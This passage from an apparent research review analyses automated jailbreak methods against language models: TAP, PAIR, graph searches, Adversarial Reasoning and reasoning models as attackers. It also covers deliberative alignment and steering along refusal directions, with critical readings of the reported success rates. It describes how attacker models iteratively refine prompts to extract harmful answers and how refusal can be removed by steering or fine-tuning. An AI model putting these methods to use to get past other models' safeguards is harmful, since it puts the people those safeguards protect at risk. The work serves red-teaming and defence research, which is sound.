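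With 50 requests, each one counts for two percentage points, and small gaps can easily be due to chance. By the usual approximation for two independent samples, the 95% interval for TAP's lead runs from 14 to 46 points on GPT-4 and from 18 to 54 on Claude 3 Opus. On GPT-4o it runs from 3 to 29, so the evidence for a lead is weaker there. The gap on Llama-2 is only two requests, too small to be evidence of a difference. Both methods were tested on the same requests, so comparing them request by request might narrow these intervals, but the paper gives only totals.

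The judge, GPT-4, is another source of error because it wrongly counted 13% of unsuccessful responses as jailbreaks. When Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the responses themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP still did better, but its lead over PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo was 18 points, compared with 40 with GPT-4's labels. The evidence that TAP outperforms PAIR is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of its lead.

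TAP's prompts were no more general than PAIR's. TAP found 45 prompts that worked on GPT-4, and 29 of them also worked on GPT-4 Turbo. For PAIR, the figures were 30 and 19, so about 64% transferred in both cases. Branching seems to help find a prompt that works on a particular target rather than a weakness that many models share.

### What branching and pruning contribute

To test the two parts of the method separately, Mehrotra and colleagues ran TAP on GPT-4 Turbo once without branching and once without the off-topic check. PAIR has neither, so its result on the same target completes the comparison.

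| | No off-topic check | Off-topic check |
|---|---|---|
| **One revision per prompt** | 44%, 47.1 queries (PAIR) | 48%, 33.1 queries |
| **Four revisions per prompt** | 72%, 55.4 queries | 84%, 22.5 queries (TAP) |

The gap between 84% and 48% is too large to be due to chance, with an interval of 19 to 53 points. The gap between 84% and 72% is six requests, and its interval of −4 to 28 points includes zero, so these data can't establish that the off-topic check raises the success rate. They do suggest that the check saves queries, since the average number of queries more than doubled without it.

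Removing the filter can lower the success rate, even though the target then receives all the same prompts and more, because this version still keeps only the ten highest-scoring prompts in each round. If twenty of forty prompts are off-topic, they compete with the rest for those ten places. In the book-club example, a question about the ending may get a refusal and a score of 1, while a question about the film's cast gets a friendly answer that gives nothing away, which the judge might score 1 or 2. With ties broken arbitrarily, the off-topic prompts can take most or all of the places.

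Off-topic prompts also harm later rounds, because the attacker tends to stay off-topic. When Mehrotra and colleagues considered whether sending a few off-topic prompts might help the attacker learn from its mistake, they found that a prompt was instead up to 50% more likely to be off-topic if the previous one had been.

The test of branching is harder to interpret. A search with one revision per prompt sends far fewer queries than a full tree, so Mehrotra and colleagues repeated it 40 times for each request and counted the request as a success if any repetition worked. With ten rounds per repetition, a failed request could have used up to 400 queries. Yet the average over all 50 requests, 26 of which failed, was only 33.1 queries. The failed requests therefore averaged at most 64 queries each, or fewer than two per repetition, even if the successful ones used none.

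The likely explanation is that the off-topic check ended most lines almost immediately. A line with a single prompt ends when the check removes that prompt. If half of all prompts are off-topic, such a line sends about one query on average before it ends, so 40 lines would send about 40 queries for a failed request, which fits the reported figures well. The comparison was therefore between a tree and roughly 40 opening attempts with hardly any revision.

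Some of the 36-point gap, then, probably comes from having four revisions, so that a branch survives when one or two go off-topic. Some may come from revision itself, since 40 nearly fresh attempts did much worse than a tree that used fewer queries. That would be a larger effect than most of the evidence on PAIR suggests. But the fresh attempts all started from an empty record, where the attacker tends to repeat itself, so they were a weak form of repeated sampling. A better control would replace any off-topic prompt in the single lines.

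TAP also depends heavily on its evaluator. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in that role, the success rate fell from 84% to about 4%. GPT-3.5 repeatedly marked failed attempts as successes, so searches ended after an average of 4.4 queries. PAIR's judge mattered much less in a test by Panfilov and colleagues, which counted an attack as successful if any of its prompts worked.

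### TAP against newer models

Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, compared TAP with PAIR at the same number of queries. From the first ten queries of each search on 100 AdvBench requests, they took the response the method rated highest and had a separate model judge it. With Mixtral as the attacker, TAP succeeded on 62% of requests against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 67% against GPT-4.1-mini and 15% against Claude Haiku 5.5. PAIR succeeded on 22%, 39% and 2%, respectively. These are small commercial models, but two of the three date from 2026, and TAP's lead on all three is too large to be chance.

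Ten queries is a hard test for PAIR, however. Tan and colleagues ran it with thirty lines in parallel, so its first ten queries may all have been opening prompts, with no revision. TAP writes only four prompts in its first round and can then start revising them. The comparison shows that TAP makes better use of very few queries, but not that it would keep the same lead in a full search.

TAP's advantage over PAIR also varies with the attacker and the measure. Against the open model Qwen2.5-7B, TAP had a success rate of 76% and PAIR 57% when Mixtral was the attacker. With the weaker Vicuna, TAP's rate fell to 32%, below PAIR's 37%. A second measure scores how useful a response is for the harmful request, from 0 to 1. On the three commercial models, TAP averaged 0.488 and PAIR 0.447, though PAIR scored slightly higher on Claude Haiku 5.5. So TAP's extra successes did not make its responses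 much more useful on average.

Morasso and colleagues examined the attacker's influence more fully by running TAP with five different attackers against GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, three times on the usual 50 requests. Success rates ranged from 41% with a small Granite model to 94% with Kimi K2.5. Size alone did not explain the differences, since an attacker with 8 billion parameters reached 88.7% and one with 70 billion reached only 57.7%.

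Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *TRAP*, report a 0% success rate against the same target for TAP and for each of the four other methods they tried. They used all 520 AdvBench requests, different settings and a different judge, and the two papers do not show which difference matters most. TAP's success rate evidently depends on more than TAP and the target model.

### Later trees and graphs

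TAP keeps its branches separate. *Graph of Attacks* (Akbar-Tajari, Pilehvar and Mahmoody, 2025) extends TAP by letting the attacker read attempts from neighbouring branches before it writes a new prompt. In the book-club tree, the attacker's input when revising A3 would then include B1's score of 6. Because one prompt can draw on several earlier ones, the search forms a graph instead of a tree. The method also ranks new prompts by relevance and sends at most ten per round to the target.

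With Vicuna as the attacker, the graph search succeeded on 20% of the 50 requests against Llama-2, compared with TAP's 4%, and on 94% against GPT-4, compared with 90%. The gain on Llama-2 is eight requests, which is probably more than chance. The gain on GPT-4 is two requests, and the graph search averaged more queries there (34.3, compared with 28.8). Most of the figures for TAP and PAIR are identical to those in the TAP paper, so Akbar-Tajari and colleagues may have copied them rather than run the methods again. If so, any changes in the target and the judge between the two studies could also affect the comparison.

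The paper's result for Claude 3 is unusable because one table gives 68% and another gives 12%, apparently for the same attacker and target. The 68% is also listed with an average of 109.3 queries, which is more than the 100 that the published algorithm allows.

Replacing Vicuna with Mixtral as the attacker raised the graph search's success rate on Llama-2 from 20% to 62%. This was a much larger change than switching from tree to graph produced, and it agrees with what Morasso and colleagues found for TAP.

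Morasso and colleagues' own method runs six copies of TAP's search in parallel, each with different instructions for the attacker. Success against GPT-OSS 120B rose to between 97% and 100% for all five attackers, while the number of queries per request rose from between 30 and 69 to between 88 and 169. With the 70-billion-parameter attacker, success rose by 39.6 percentage points, but 34.7 of those points came from just giving ordinary TAP fuller instructions. The parallel searches mainly increased the number of different successful prompts, which is useful to a developer who wants training data for a defence. The paper only estimates how six ordinary TAP searches per request would perform, although that would be the natural control.

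Tan and colleagues also propose their own method, with six parallel lines and a judge that reports separately on how relevant, specific and complete a response is. A line that runs out of approaches can restart from the best point any line has reached. With ten queries, the method succeeded on an average of 84.4% of requests across five small open models, compared with 72.6% for TAP. On the three commercial models, it averaged 54.3%, compared with 48.0% for TAP.

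The more detailed feedback and more varied opening prompts are likelier causes than sharing between lines, though the paper does not test them separately. Sharing can hardly be the cause because a line restarts only after trying all six approaches on the method's list, and six lines that divide ten queries get fewer than two each. Feedback seems especially valuable to a weak attacker. With Vicuna as the attacker, the new method still succeeded on 78% of requests against Qwen2.5-7B, while TAP dropped to 32%.

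TRAP, the method of Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, instead uses a tree as a fixed catalogue of 164 general approaches, sorted from broad to specific. For each attempt, the program follows a path from the root to one approach, then raises or lowers its preference for every choice on that path according to the judge's score. It keeps these preferences from one request to the next, whereas TAP starts each request from scratch. With at most ten queries per request, TRAP succeeded on 46% to 98% of requests against six models, compared with 4% to 32% for TAP.

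The size of that lead depends on the set-up. The baselines kept their original settings instead of the limit of ten queries, and TRAP began with a store of prompts that had already worked elsewhere. It also learned from the same judge that decided the final result. When Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh had nine judges rescore responses from two of the targets, no method came first under all nine.

They also tested whether the tree itself helps by comparing it with a flat list of the same 36 approaches on 52 requests. The tree succeeded on one more request than the list on four of the six models, four more on a fifth, and two fewer on the sixth, an average gain of about two percentage points. By contrast, removing the store of successful prompts from the full version lowered its success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 61.5% to 23.1%.

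## What the attacker's reasoning adds

Researchers often claim that an attacker model in these searches does better when it reasons step by step, but few of the experiments behind this claim vary only the reasoning. The claim is plausible, since a model that works out why its last prompt failed should write a better one than a model that just tries again. Chao and colleagues made the claim for PAIR, and since 2025 researchers have made stronger versions of it for reasoning models.

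### PAIR without its written assessment

Chao and colleagues measured what the attacker's assessment before each new prompt contributes by removing the instructions for it. With Mixtral attacking Vicuna in 2024, success on the 100 JailbreakBench requests fell from 93% to 87%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning improves the attacker's search.

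A gap of six requests in 100 is weak support for that. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.93 × 0.07 / 100 + 0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.042

which gives a 95% interval from −2 to 14 points. Both runs used the same requests, so comparing them request by request would be more sensitive, but the paper reports only totals. At best for the claim, the full version succeeded wherever the reduced one did, plus six more times. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. If a single request went the other way, so that the split was seven to one, the figure would be 7%.

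A more direct reason for doubt is that the same default setting, with the same attacker and target, scored 88% instead of 93% in the paper's main experiment. Chao and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the attacker ran at temperature 1, so its prompts vary from run to run. Compared with the 88% result, the attacker without the assessment succeeded on only one fewer request. A study would need roughly 390 requests in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of six points.

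The assessment also had little chance to help in this test, because PAIR usually succeeded against Vicuna by the second round and the attacker has nothing to assess in the first round. A harder target would have left more room for improvement.

Removing the worked examples from the attacker's instructions had a larger effect. Success fell to 76%, 17 points below the 93% run and 12 below the 88% run. Chao and colleagues noticed that the prompts became more direct and less creative. For this attacker, seeing examples apparently mattered more than writing an assessment. The two are not fully separate, though, because the examples included some reasoning about why a prompt might work.

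### Prompted and trained reasoning

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the attacker's thinking more directly, describing its value as still debated. Asking their attacker, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, to think before writing a prompt did not improve its success. Thinking helped considerably once they had fine-tuned the model on examples that included it. The paper presents this result as curves, without numerical values or intervals, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

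The difference may come from how they made the examples. They took about 2,000 jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected and had a model write planning that could have led to prompts like these. The fine-tuned attacker's reasoning therefore drew on knowledge of existing jailbreaks. A general-purpose model that is only told to think has much less of that knowledge to work with.

After this stage, Guo and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which had it try many prompts and made the successful kinds more likely. The finished model averaged about 65% on HarmBench across eight targets, compared with 46% for TAP and 42% for PAIR. A version trained without the 2,000 examples averaged 56%. Both versions think before they write, so the nine-point gap reflects the effect of the examples rather than the thinking.

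Unlike PAIR's attacker, this one writes each prompt from the request alone and never reads the target's response. It has no refusal to diagnose, so any benefit from its reasoning must come from planning an approach in advance.

### Learning from a near miss

Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no verdict gives an attacker too little information to reason about a failure. Suppose the book-club chatbot refuses two prompts. It had a 1 in 100,000 chance of beginning its answer to the first with "The novel ends with", and a 1 in 1,000 chance for the second. A judge returns 0 for both. A loss like GCG's, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 11.5 for the first and 6.9 for the second, so the attacker can tell that the second prompt came closer.

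Their method, Adversarial Reasoning, uses this loss to search over the attacker's instructions instead of over individual prompts. If S is a set of instructions, the attacker writes prompts P from S, and the aim is to

find S that minimises −log p(agreeing opening | P), where P ~ attacker(S)

Each round has five steps.

1. The program takes the best instructions found so far, and the attacker writes 16 prompts from them.
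2. The program calculates the loss for each prompt and sorts the prompts from best to worst.
3. A feedback model reads samples from the sorted list and describes what makes the better prompts better. It does this eight times, with different samples.
4. A refining model uses each description to write a new version of the instructions.
5. The program scores each new version by the lowest loss among 16 prompts written from it, and keeps the 32 best versions.

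The search runs for 15 rounds. Earlier versions stay on the list, so the search can return to one if the new ones turn out worse, which TAP cannot do. The same model acts as the attacker, the feedback model and the refining model, so the method has no help from a stronger one.

Sabbaghi and colleagues tested it on 50 HarmBench requests, with Mixtral as the attacker. The hardened models in the table are versions that their developers trained further to resist attacks.

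| Target | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3 8B | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3 8B, hardened | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B, hardened | 32% | 40% | 70% |
| R2D2, hardened | 98% | 100% | 100% |

(PAIR's 34% on Llama-2 is far above the 4% that Chao and colleagues reported with the same attacker. The two studies used different requests and different judges.)

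The lead over TAP is six requests on each of the three Llama models. Any one of these leads could be chance, although all three are the same size. The 30-point lead on the hardened Mistral is too large to be chance.

Adversarial Reasoning's advantage was greatest with a weak attacker. When Vicuna replaced Mixtral as the attacker against Llama-3 8B, the success rate fell from 66% to 20% for PAIR and from 76% to 18% for TAP, but only from 88% to 64% for Adversarial Reasoning. With that method's better feedback, Vicuna did about as well as Mixtral did with PAIR.

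One experiment suggests that the written analysis contributes to the attack's success. Sabbaghi and colleagues reversed the order of the prompts given to the feedback model, so that it explained why the worse prompts were better. Its advice reversed too, and the success rate dropped. The number of steps and the amount of computation had not changed, so the difference came from the content of the analysis. This supports the claim that reasoning helps an attacker when it has accurate, detailed feedback to reason about, which is narrower than the claim that reasoning helps in general.

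The comparison with PAIR and TAP shows less clearly what the reasoning adds, because Adversarial Reasoning also uses more computation. For each request, it sends the target 240 prompts, while a standard PAIR search sends at most 90. It also makes about 1,900 loss calculations per request, each of which runs the target model again.

Closed models don't normally reveal the token probabilities needed to calculate the loss, so Sabbaghi and colleagues averaged the loss over three open models, then sent the closed model every prompt the search produced. Against OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, this succeeded on 56% of requests, compared with 20% for TAP and 16% for PAIR. Sending only the most promising prompt, chosen with one open model, succeeded on 10% to 14% of requests, so the 56% rate depends largely on sending many prompts.

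Among other closed models from 2024, the method had a higher success rate than TAP on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (36% against 28%) and a slightly lower one on GPT-4o (86% against 88%). On Cygnet, a hardened Llama-3 with a strict filter, it succeeded on one request in 50.

The o1-preview figures are also somewhat noisy. With Llama-2 as the only stand-in, the single best prompt succeeded on 10% of requests, but the full set of prompts, which should have included that one, succeeded on only 6%. The difference is two requests, far too few to account for the lead over TAP.

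Later work suggests that useful feedback doesn't have to come from token probabilities. Tan and colleagues used a more detailed judge that read only text, and it seemed to help Vicuna in particular.

*GPT-Red* (2026) also grades text, but it uses the grades to update the attacker's weights, whereas PAIR only adds them to the text the attacker reads. A rubric measures how close the target's response is to the most harmful possible answer. Training pushes the attacker to raise this score and the target to lower it. An attacker could exploit a loose rubric, so the researchers discard prompts that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for it in another form. They also discard prompts that don't resemble a plausible user's conversation.

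*Red-TTT* (2026) applies this kind of training during the attack itself. It argues that when an attacker's weights are fixed, its success depends almost entirely on how many prompts it can try. Its attacker writes a group of prompts, scores the target's replies and updates its own weights before writing the next group. The method needs only ordinary access to the target, but the user must be able to change the attacker's weights. The attacker needs no explicit assessment of the target because what it learns goes into its weights instead of a written record.

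### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, make the strongest claim for the attacker's reasoning. They instructed four reasoning models to get a harmful answer from another model, then let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful requests. The attacker could plan in reasoning hidden from the target. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with harmless questions and move gradually towards its goal.

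Three judging models rated each of the 25,200 responses from 0 to 5. Only a 5, which meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

| Attacker | Requests with a success | Mean score | Refusals from targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

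The differences between targets were just as large. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B each to 71.43%, and GPT-4o to 61.43%. The rates were 34.29% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 32.86% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 2.86%, or two of the 70 requests, for Claude 4 Sonnet.

The study's headline success rate of 97.14% counts a request as a success if any of its 360 responses, spread across 36 attacker-target pairs, got the top score. That happened for 68 of the 70 requests. The rates for individual models also combine several pairs. The preprint (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) gives a 95% interval of 81% to 95% for DeepSeek-R1's 90% success rate, which is the interval for 63 successes out of 70. So R1's rate counts a request as a success if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring answer, and each target's rate counts a request as a success if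 any of the four attackers got one.

Single responses succeeded far less often. The share with the top score ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. These figures include the early turns of each conversation, when the attacker had usually not asked for anything harmful yet, so they understate how often a whole conversation succeeded. Even so, the 97.14% figure means that nearly every request succeeded against at least one of the nine targets, not that a particular attacker has a 97.14% chance of succeeding against a particular target.

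#### The non-reasoning control

The preprint didn't include an attacker without reasoning, which is the control needed to tell whether reasoning was responsible. Its only control was sending the requests directly to the targets, and the average score was below 0.5. This shows that the attackers' conversations made a difference, but a non-reasoning model might have produced the same conversations.

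For the published version, Hagendorff and colleagues added a test in which they gave DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, the same instructions as the other attackers. They chose it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse the role. Its conversations scored an average of 0.885, and only four of 900 responses scored 5. They conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

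The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 is the most informative, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. R1's average of 1.845 was about twice V3's. The gap in ability may be even wider, since R1 often stopped asking once it had succeeded, which lowered its average. Both models used the same conversation format, so the format can't explain the difference.

However, the control covers only ten randomly chosen requests, since its 900 responses come from nine targets over ten turns. If those ten happened to be hard, V3's average would be too low. The training that taught R1 to reason also changed it in other ways, so the two models differ in more than their use of reasoning during the attack. A better test would compare a single model with its reasoning turned on and off.

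Reasoning may have helped R1, but it did not make every reasoning model a good attacker. Qwen3 235B is also a reasoning model and had the same instructions, yet its average of 0.55 was below V3's.

The attacker's instructions suggested persuasive strategies and explained how to build up a conversation and respond to refusals. When Hagendorff and colleagues replaced these instructions with a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to succeed. The attackers mostly used the strategies in the instructions, with little creativity beyond them. The reasoning seems to have helped the models carry out a human-written plan over ten turns, which is less than "autonomous" in the paper's title implies.

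### Reasoning or general capability

Reasoning models are usually more capable than older models in many respects, so a reasoning model might be a better attacker for reasons other than its reasoning. This is a serious alternative because Panfilov and colleagues found that success rose with general capability across 22 attackers, none of them reasoning models. The attackers came from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

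The study describes this relationship with a curve based on the gap between attacker and target. It first converts each model's score on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, as a fraction p between 0 and 1, to a scale without upper or lower limits:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap is the difference between the two converted scores,

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the median curve across the targets, leaving out the Llama models that did not fit the pattern, is

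logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The strongest attackers in the study scored about 0.62. Against a target that also scores 0.62, the gap is zero and the curve gives a success rate of 31%. The rate is 68% against a weaker target scoring 0.40, and 9% against a stronger one scoring 0.80. These rates are for the most successful of four attack methods, with up to 25 attempts each.

This curve predicts that an attacker that is good enough today will become less effective as targets improve, and that a new, stronger open model will make existing targets more vulnerable. Panfilov and colleagues also use it to forecast that human testers will become less effective, treating a person as an attacker who scores 0.898 on a multiple-choice test. That forecast is much more speculative, since such a score is a crude measure of how well someone can talk a model into something.

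It is less certain which kind of capability matters. An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores on the social-science parts of the benchmark, which include psychology, and less strongly with its scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight. If success depended mainly on multi-step deduction, mathematics scores might have predicted it better. But capable models score well on nearly everything, so all the correlations were high, and the differences between them are only slight evidence about the cause.

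The choice of attacker can also make a method look better than it is. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, did worse than PAIR and TAP when Panfilov and colleagues gave all of them the same number of queries. They attribute its strong original results to its attacker, GPT-4. If a new method is tested with a strong attacker, the older methods it is compared with need to use that attacker too.

Models trained specifically for attacks may fall outside the curve, and so may capable models that do not cooperate. Guo and colleagues trained an attack model with only 7 billion parameters that outperformed PAIR and TAP on average. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make a weak model a much stronger attacker than its benchmark score predicts.

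### Attackers that refuse or reveal their aim

The attacker is usually a chatbot with its own safety training, and it may refuse to write the attack prompts. This is one reason early studies used Vicuna and Mixtral, which had little safety training.

Newer models still have this problem. Most of the instruction-tuned models that *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested refused to act as the attacker, which has to fill in a structured form with a plan, its reasoning and the next prompt. Llama-3.3-70B failed in two ways. Sometimes it refused outright and ignored the form, so the program could not continue. At other times it filled in the form correctly but wrote a prompt that made no real attempt at a jailbreak, and the two models could then exchange messages at length without any attack.

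Rewriting the attacker's instructions made these empty attacks less common, but not rare enough for a full experiment. The researchers ended up using only Qwen3 models.

An attacker model's outright refusal is easy to detect, but an attacker that sends only harmless prompts can distort the results. The target answers them, the judge finds nothing harmful, and the experiment records a failed attack. Anyone reading only the success rate would wrongly conclude that the target had resisted an attack. A low success rate is therefore good evidence of a safe target only if someone has checked that the prompts asked for what the attack was meant to elicit. TAP's off-topic check partly does this.

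In the conversations that Hagendorff and colleagues studied, the attackers failed in other ways, often after a promising start:

- **DeepSeek-R1** sometimes withdrew after it had obtained a harmful answer, citing safety concerns, or switched to summarising what the target had written.
- **Gemini 2.5 Flash** usually treated one success as enough, thanked the target and asked nothing more.
- **Qwen3 235B** often told the target what it was planning to ask or how it meant to persuade it, although its instructions forbade this. At other times it confused the roles and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

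Grok 3 Mini, by contrast, kept asking for more detail after a success, so it had the highest average score even though DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests. Unlike the share of requests with a success, an average over all ten turns partly measures how long an attacker persists.

Qwen3's failure is harder to interpret, because the same family supplied the only workable attackers for ATTCK-R. Model size, instructions or attack structure could each explain the different results. The structure may matter because ATTCK-R's form, like PAIR's output, has separate fields for the plan and the prompt, so a program can send the target only the prompt. In a free conversation, the model itself has to keep its plan out of its messages. If that was Qwen3's main difficulty, its low success rate was due more to revealing its plan than to poor reasoning.

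Panfilov and colleagues avoided these complications by fine-tuning their attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples until they stopped refusing. This let them compare the models' abilities, but their results describe the modified models, not the ones that developers released. The fine-tuning also shows that an attacker's refusals provide little protection when its weights are public. A company that runs a closed model can keep its safety training in place and watch for users who try to make it attack other models, but the developer of an open model can do neither once someone runs a modified copy on their own computer.

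## Reasoning in the target: protection and weakness

The target may also be a reasoning model, and researchers disagree about whether this makes it harder to jailbreak. Some argue that a model can use its reasoning to recognise a disguised request and recall the rules that apply to it. Others argue that reasoning gives an attacker more to influence, because everything the model writes before its answer affects the answer.

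### Deliberative alignment

The claim that reasoning protects a model underlies deliberative alignment, the training method OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models. In older methods, developers use their written safety rules only to decide which answers to reward, so the model has to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the rules and how to apply them.

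1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The developer puts the relevant rules in the system prompt and has a model reason about them and answer. A second model that can read the rules filters the results.
3. The developer deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what is left. The model learns to recall the rules in its reasoning without seeing them.
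4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model that can read the rules scores new answers.

Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand. For the book-club chatbot, the training examples would include reasoning about the ban on revealing the ending and whether it covers a question about one character's last scene.

According to OpenAI, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and two rival models from 2024 without refusing more harmless requests. The jailbreaks came from a fixed collection, so no attacker revised them after a refusal. The models also differed in many ways besides this training, so the comparison can't show how much the reasoning contributed.

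A version of the method that takes less compute trains a small model to imitate the safety reasoning of a larger one. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters this way and sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. Many prompts that produced an unsafe response on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time. An attacker could exploit this variation by resending a prompt, and a defender could use it by sampling several responses and choosing the safest.

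To choose a response, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each small model with its version from before the training. The two versions differed least on unsafe responses, which suggests that these responses are left over from the earlier model. Picking the response on which the versions differed most cut attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, with some loss on mathematics and general knowledge. The small models had learned to write safety reasoning, but their unsafe responses often contained it too.

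### Which attacks longer thinking weakened

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning to test whether it protects them from attacks. They did not train the models against any of the attacks.

| Test | Effect of longer thinking |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with planted instructions to answer wrongly | Attack success mostly fell towards zero |
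| Web pages with planted instructions | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| 35 known jailbreaks applied to 60 harmful requests | Resistance rose almost steadily |
| Human testers | Most attempts needed at the highest level, but little difference between the middle ones |
| Automated search on harmful requests | Little evidence of any effect |

The automated search matters most here because it resembles a single stream of PAIR, with a small reasoning model as the attacker and up to 25 attempts. On harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. But when the goal was to make the target give a wrong answer in arithmetic, the search succeeded less often as the target reasoned longer, so an adaptive attacker does not always cancel the benefit of reasoning.

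Zaremba and colleagues attribute the difference to how clear the rules were. The attacker only had to obtain information relevant to the original harmful request, and it often began by removing the harmful purpose. Similarly, someone who wants the novel's ending might ask how novels of that kind tend to end. The book-club chatbot can answer without breaking its rule, and a lenient judge might still count the answer as relevant. More thinking would not prevent this, because answering is the correct decision. The explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it with examples and doesn't count how many successes were of this kind. Some may have been real failures that longer thinking did not prevent.

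The human test is also less clear than its averages suggest. Forty testers, who did not know how long the model was thinking, collected 20 successful prompts at each of five levels. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the next three, and 22.6 at the highest. If attempts at each level were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% interval for the difference between the lowest and highest levels would be about 1 to 22 attempts.

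Prompts found at other thinking levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This comparison somewhat favours the highest level, because the prompts tried there had worked only against shorter thinking, while those tried at the lowest level had already worked against longer thinking.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. As they increased the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%, and its success at keeping a secret rose from about 60% to 80%. In both tests, the prompt stated the rule the model had to follow. Length made little difference on plain harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. Wu and colleagues also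 suggest ambiguity as the reason.

Their results were much worse when they judged the reasoning instead of the final answer. Some services show users the reasoning, which may contain the forbidden information even if the final answer is a refusal. If every token has at least a 0.01% chance of revealing something forbidden, the chance that the reasoning reveals something is at least about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiment, safety on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning grew longer. The direction of the effect partly follows from the measure, because extra text can add a violation but never remove one. Leaked information is still a practical risk for services that display reasoning, but this risk differs from that of a jailbreak that changes the answer.

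### Refusal inside the model

To find out how reasoning affects refusal, researchers have looked inside open models. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an *activation*. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* compared these activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the averages gives a *refusal direction*:

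r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

How far an activation points along r measures the model's tendency to refuse. Researchers can also add or subtract r while the model is running, which they call *steering*, to see whether its behaviour changes. In chat models without reasoning, removing this one direction reliably disabled refusal. These methods for studying refusal require the model's weights, so users of closed chatbots cannot apply them.

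Work from 2026 suggests that a single direction is too simple a description of refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds distinct directions for refusing due to lack of knowledge and refusing because a request is unsafe. Adding either direction generally made models refuse prompts they would otherwise have accepted, most strongly in Llama and least in Gemma. The choice of direction also affected the reason the model gave. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates separate directions for different categories of refusal and breaks them into finer features to see how far they overlap. The single direction may therefore be an average of several related ones.

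Refusal in reasoning models also seems to depend partly on the written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests that the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused, and steered the model towards compliance under different conditions.

| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
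| Removed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

The original reasoning protected the refusal, since steering worked much better without that reasoning. But reasoning written under steering made the model comply with almost half the requests even after the steering had stopped. The reasoning text can therefore lead the model to refuse or comply. These differences are too large to be chance, although the study covers a single model and does not identify which statements in the reasoning caused them.

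### Where in the reasoning a model decides

A chat model without reasoning has to decide whether to refuse by the time it writes its first word. A reasoning model could decide before, during or at the end of its reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) investigated this in four open models, using 1,946 prompts that ranged from borderline to clearly harmful. For each prompt, the model wrote five chains of reasoning, then five answers from each chain. A judge scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

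If the model had decided before reasoning, answers from different chains would vary no more than answers from the same chain. Suppose one chain always leads to a score of 0 and another always to 1. The standard deviation is then 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each chain. All four models showed this pattern to some extent, so the reasoning influences the outcome. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003.

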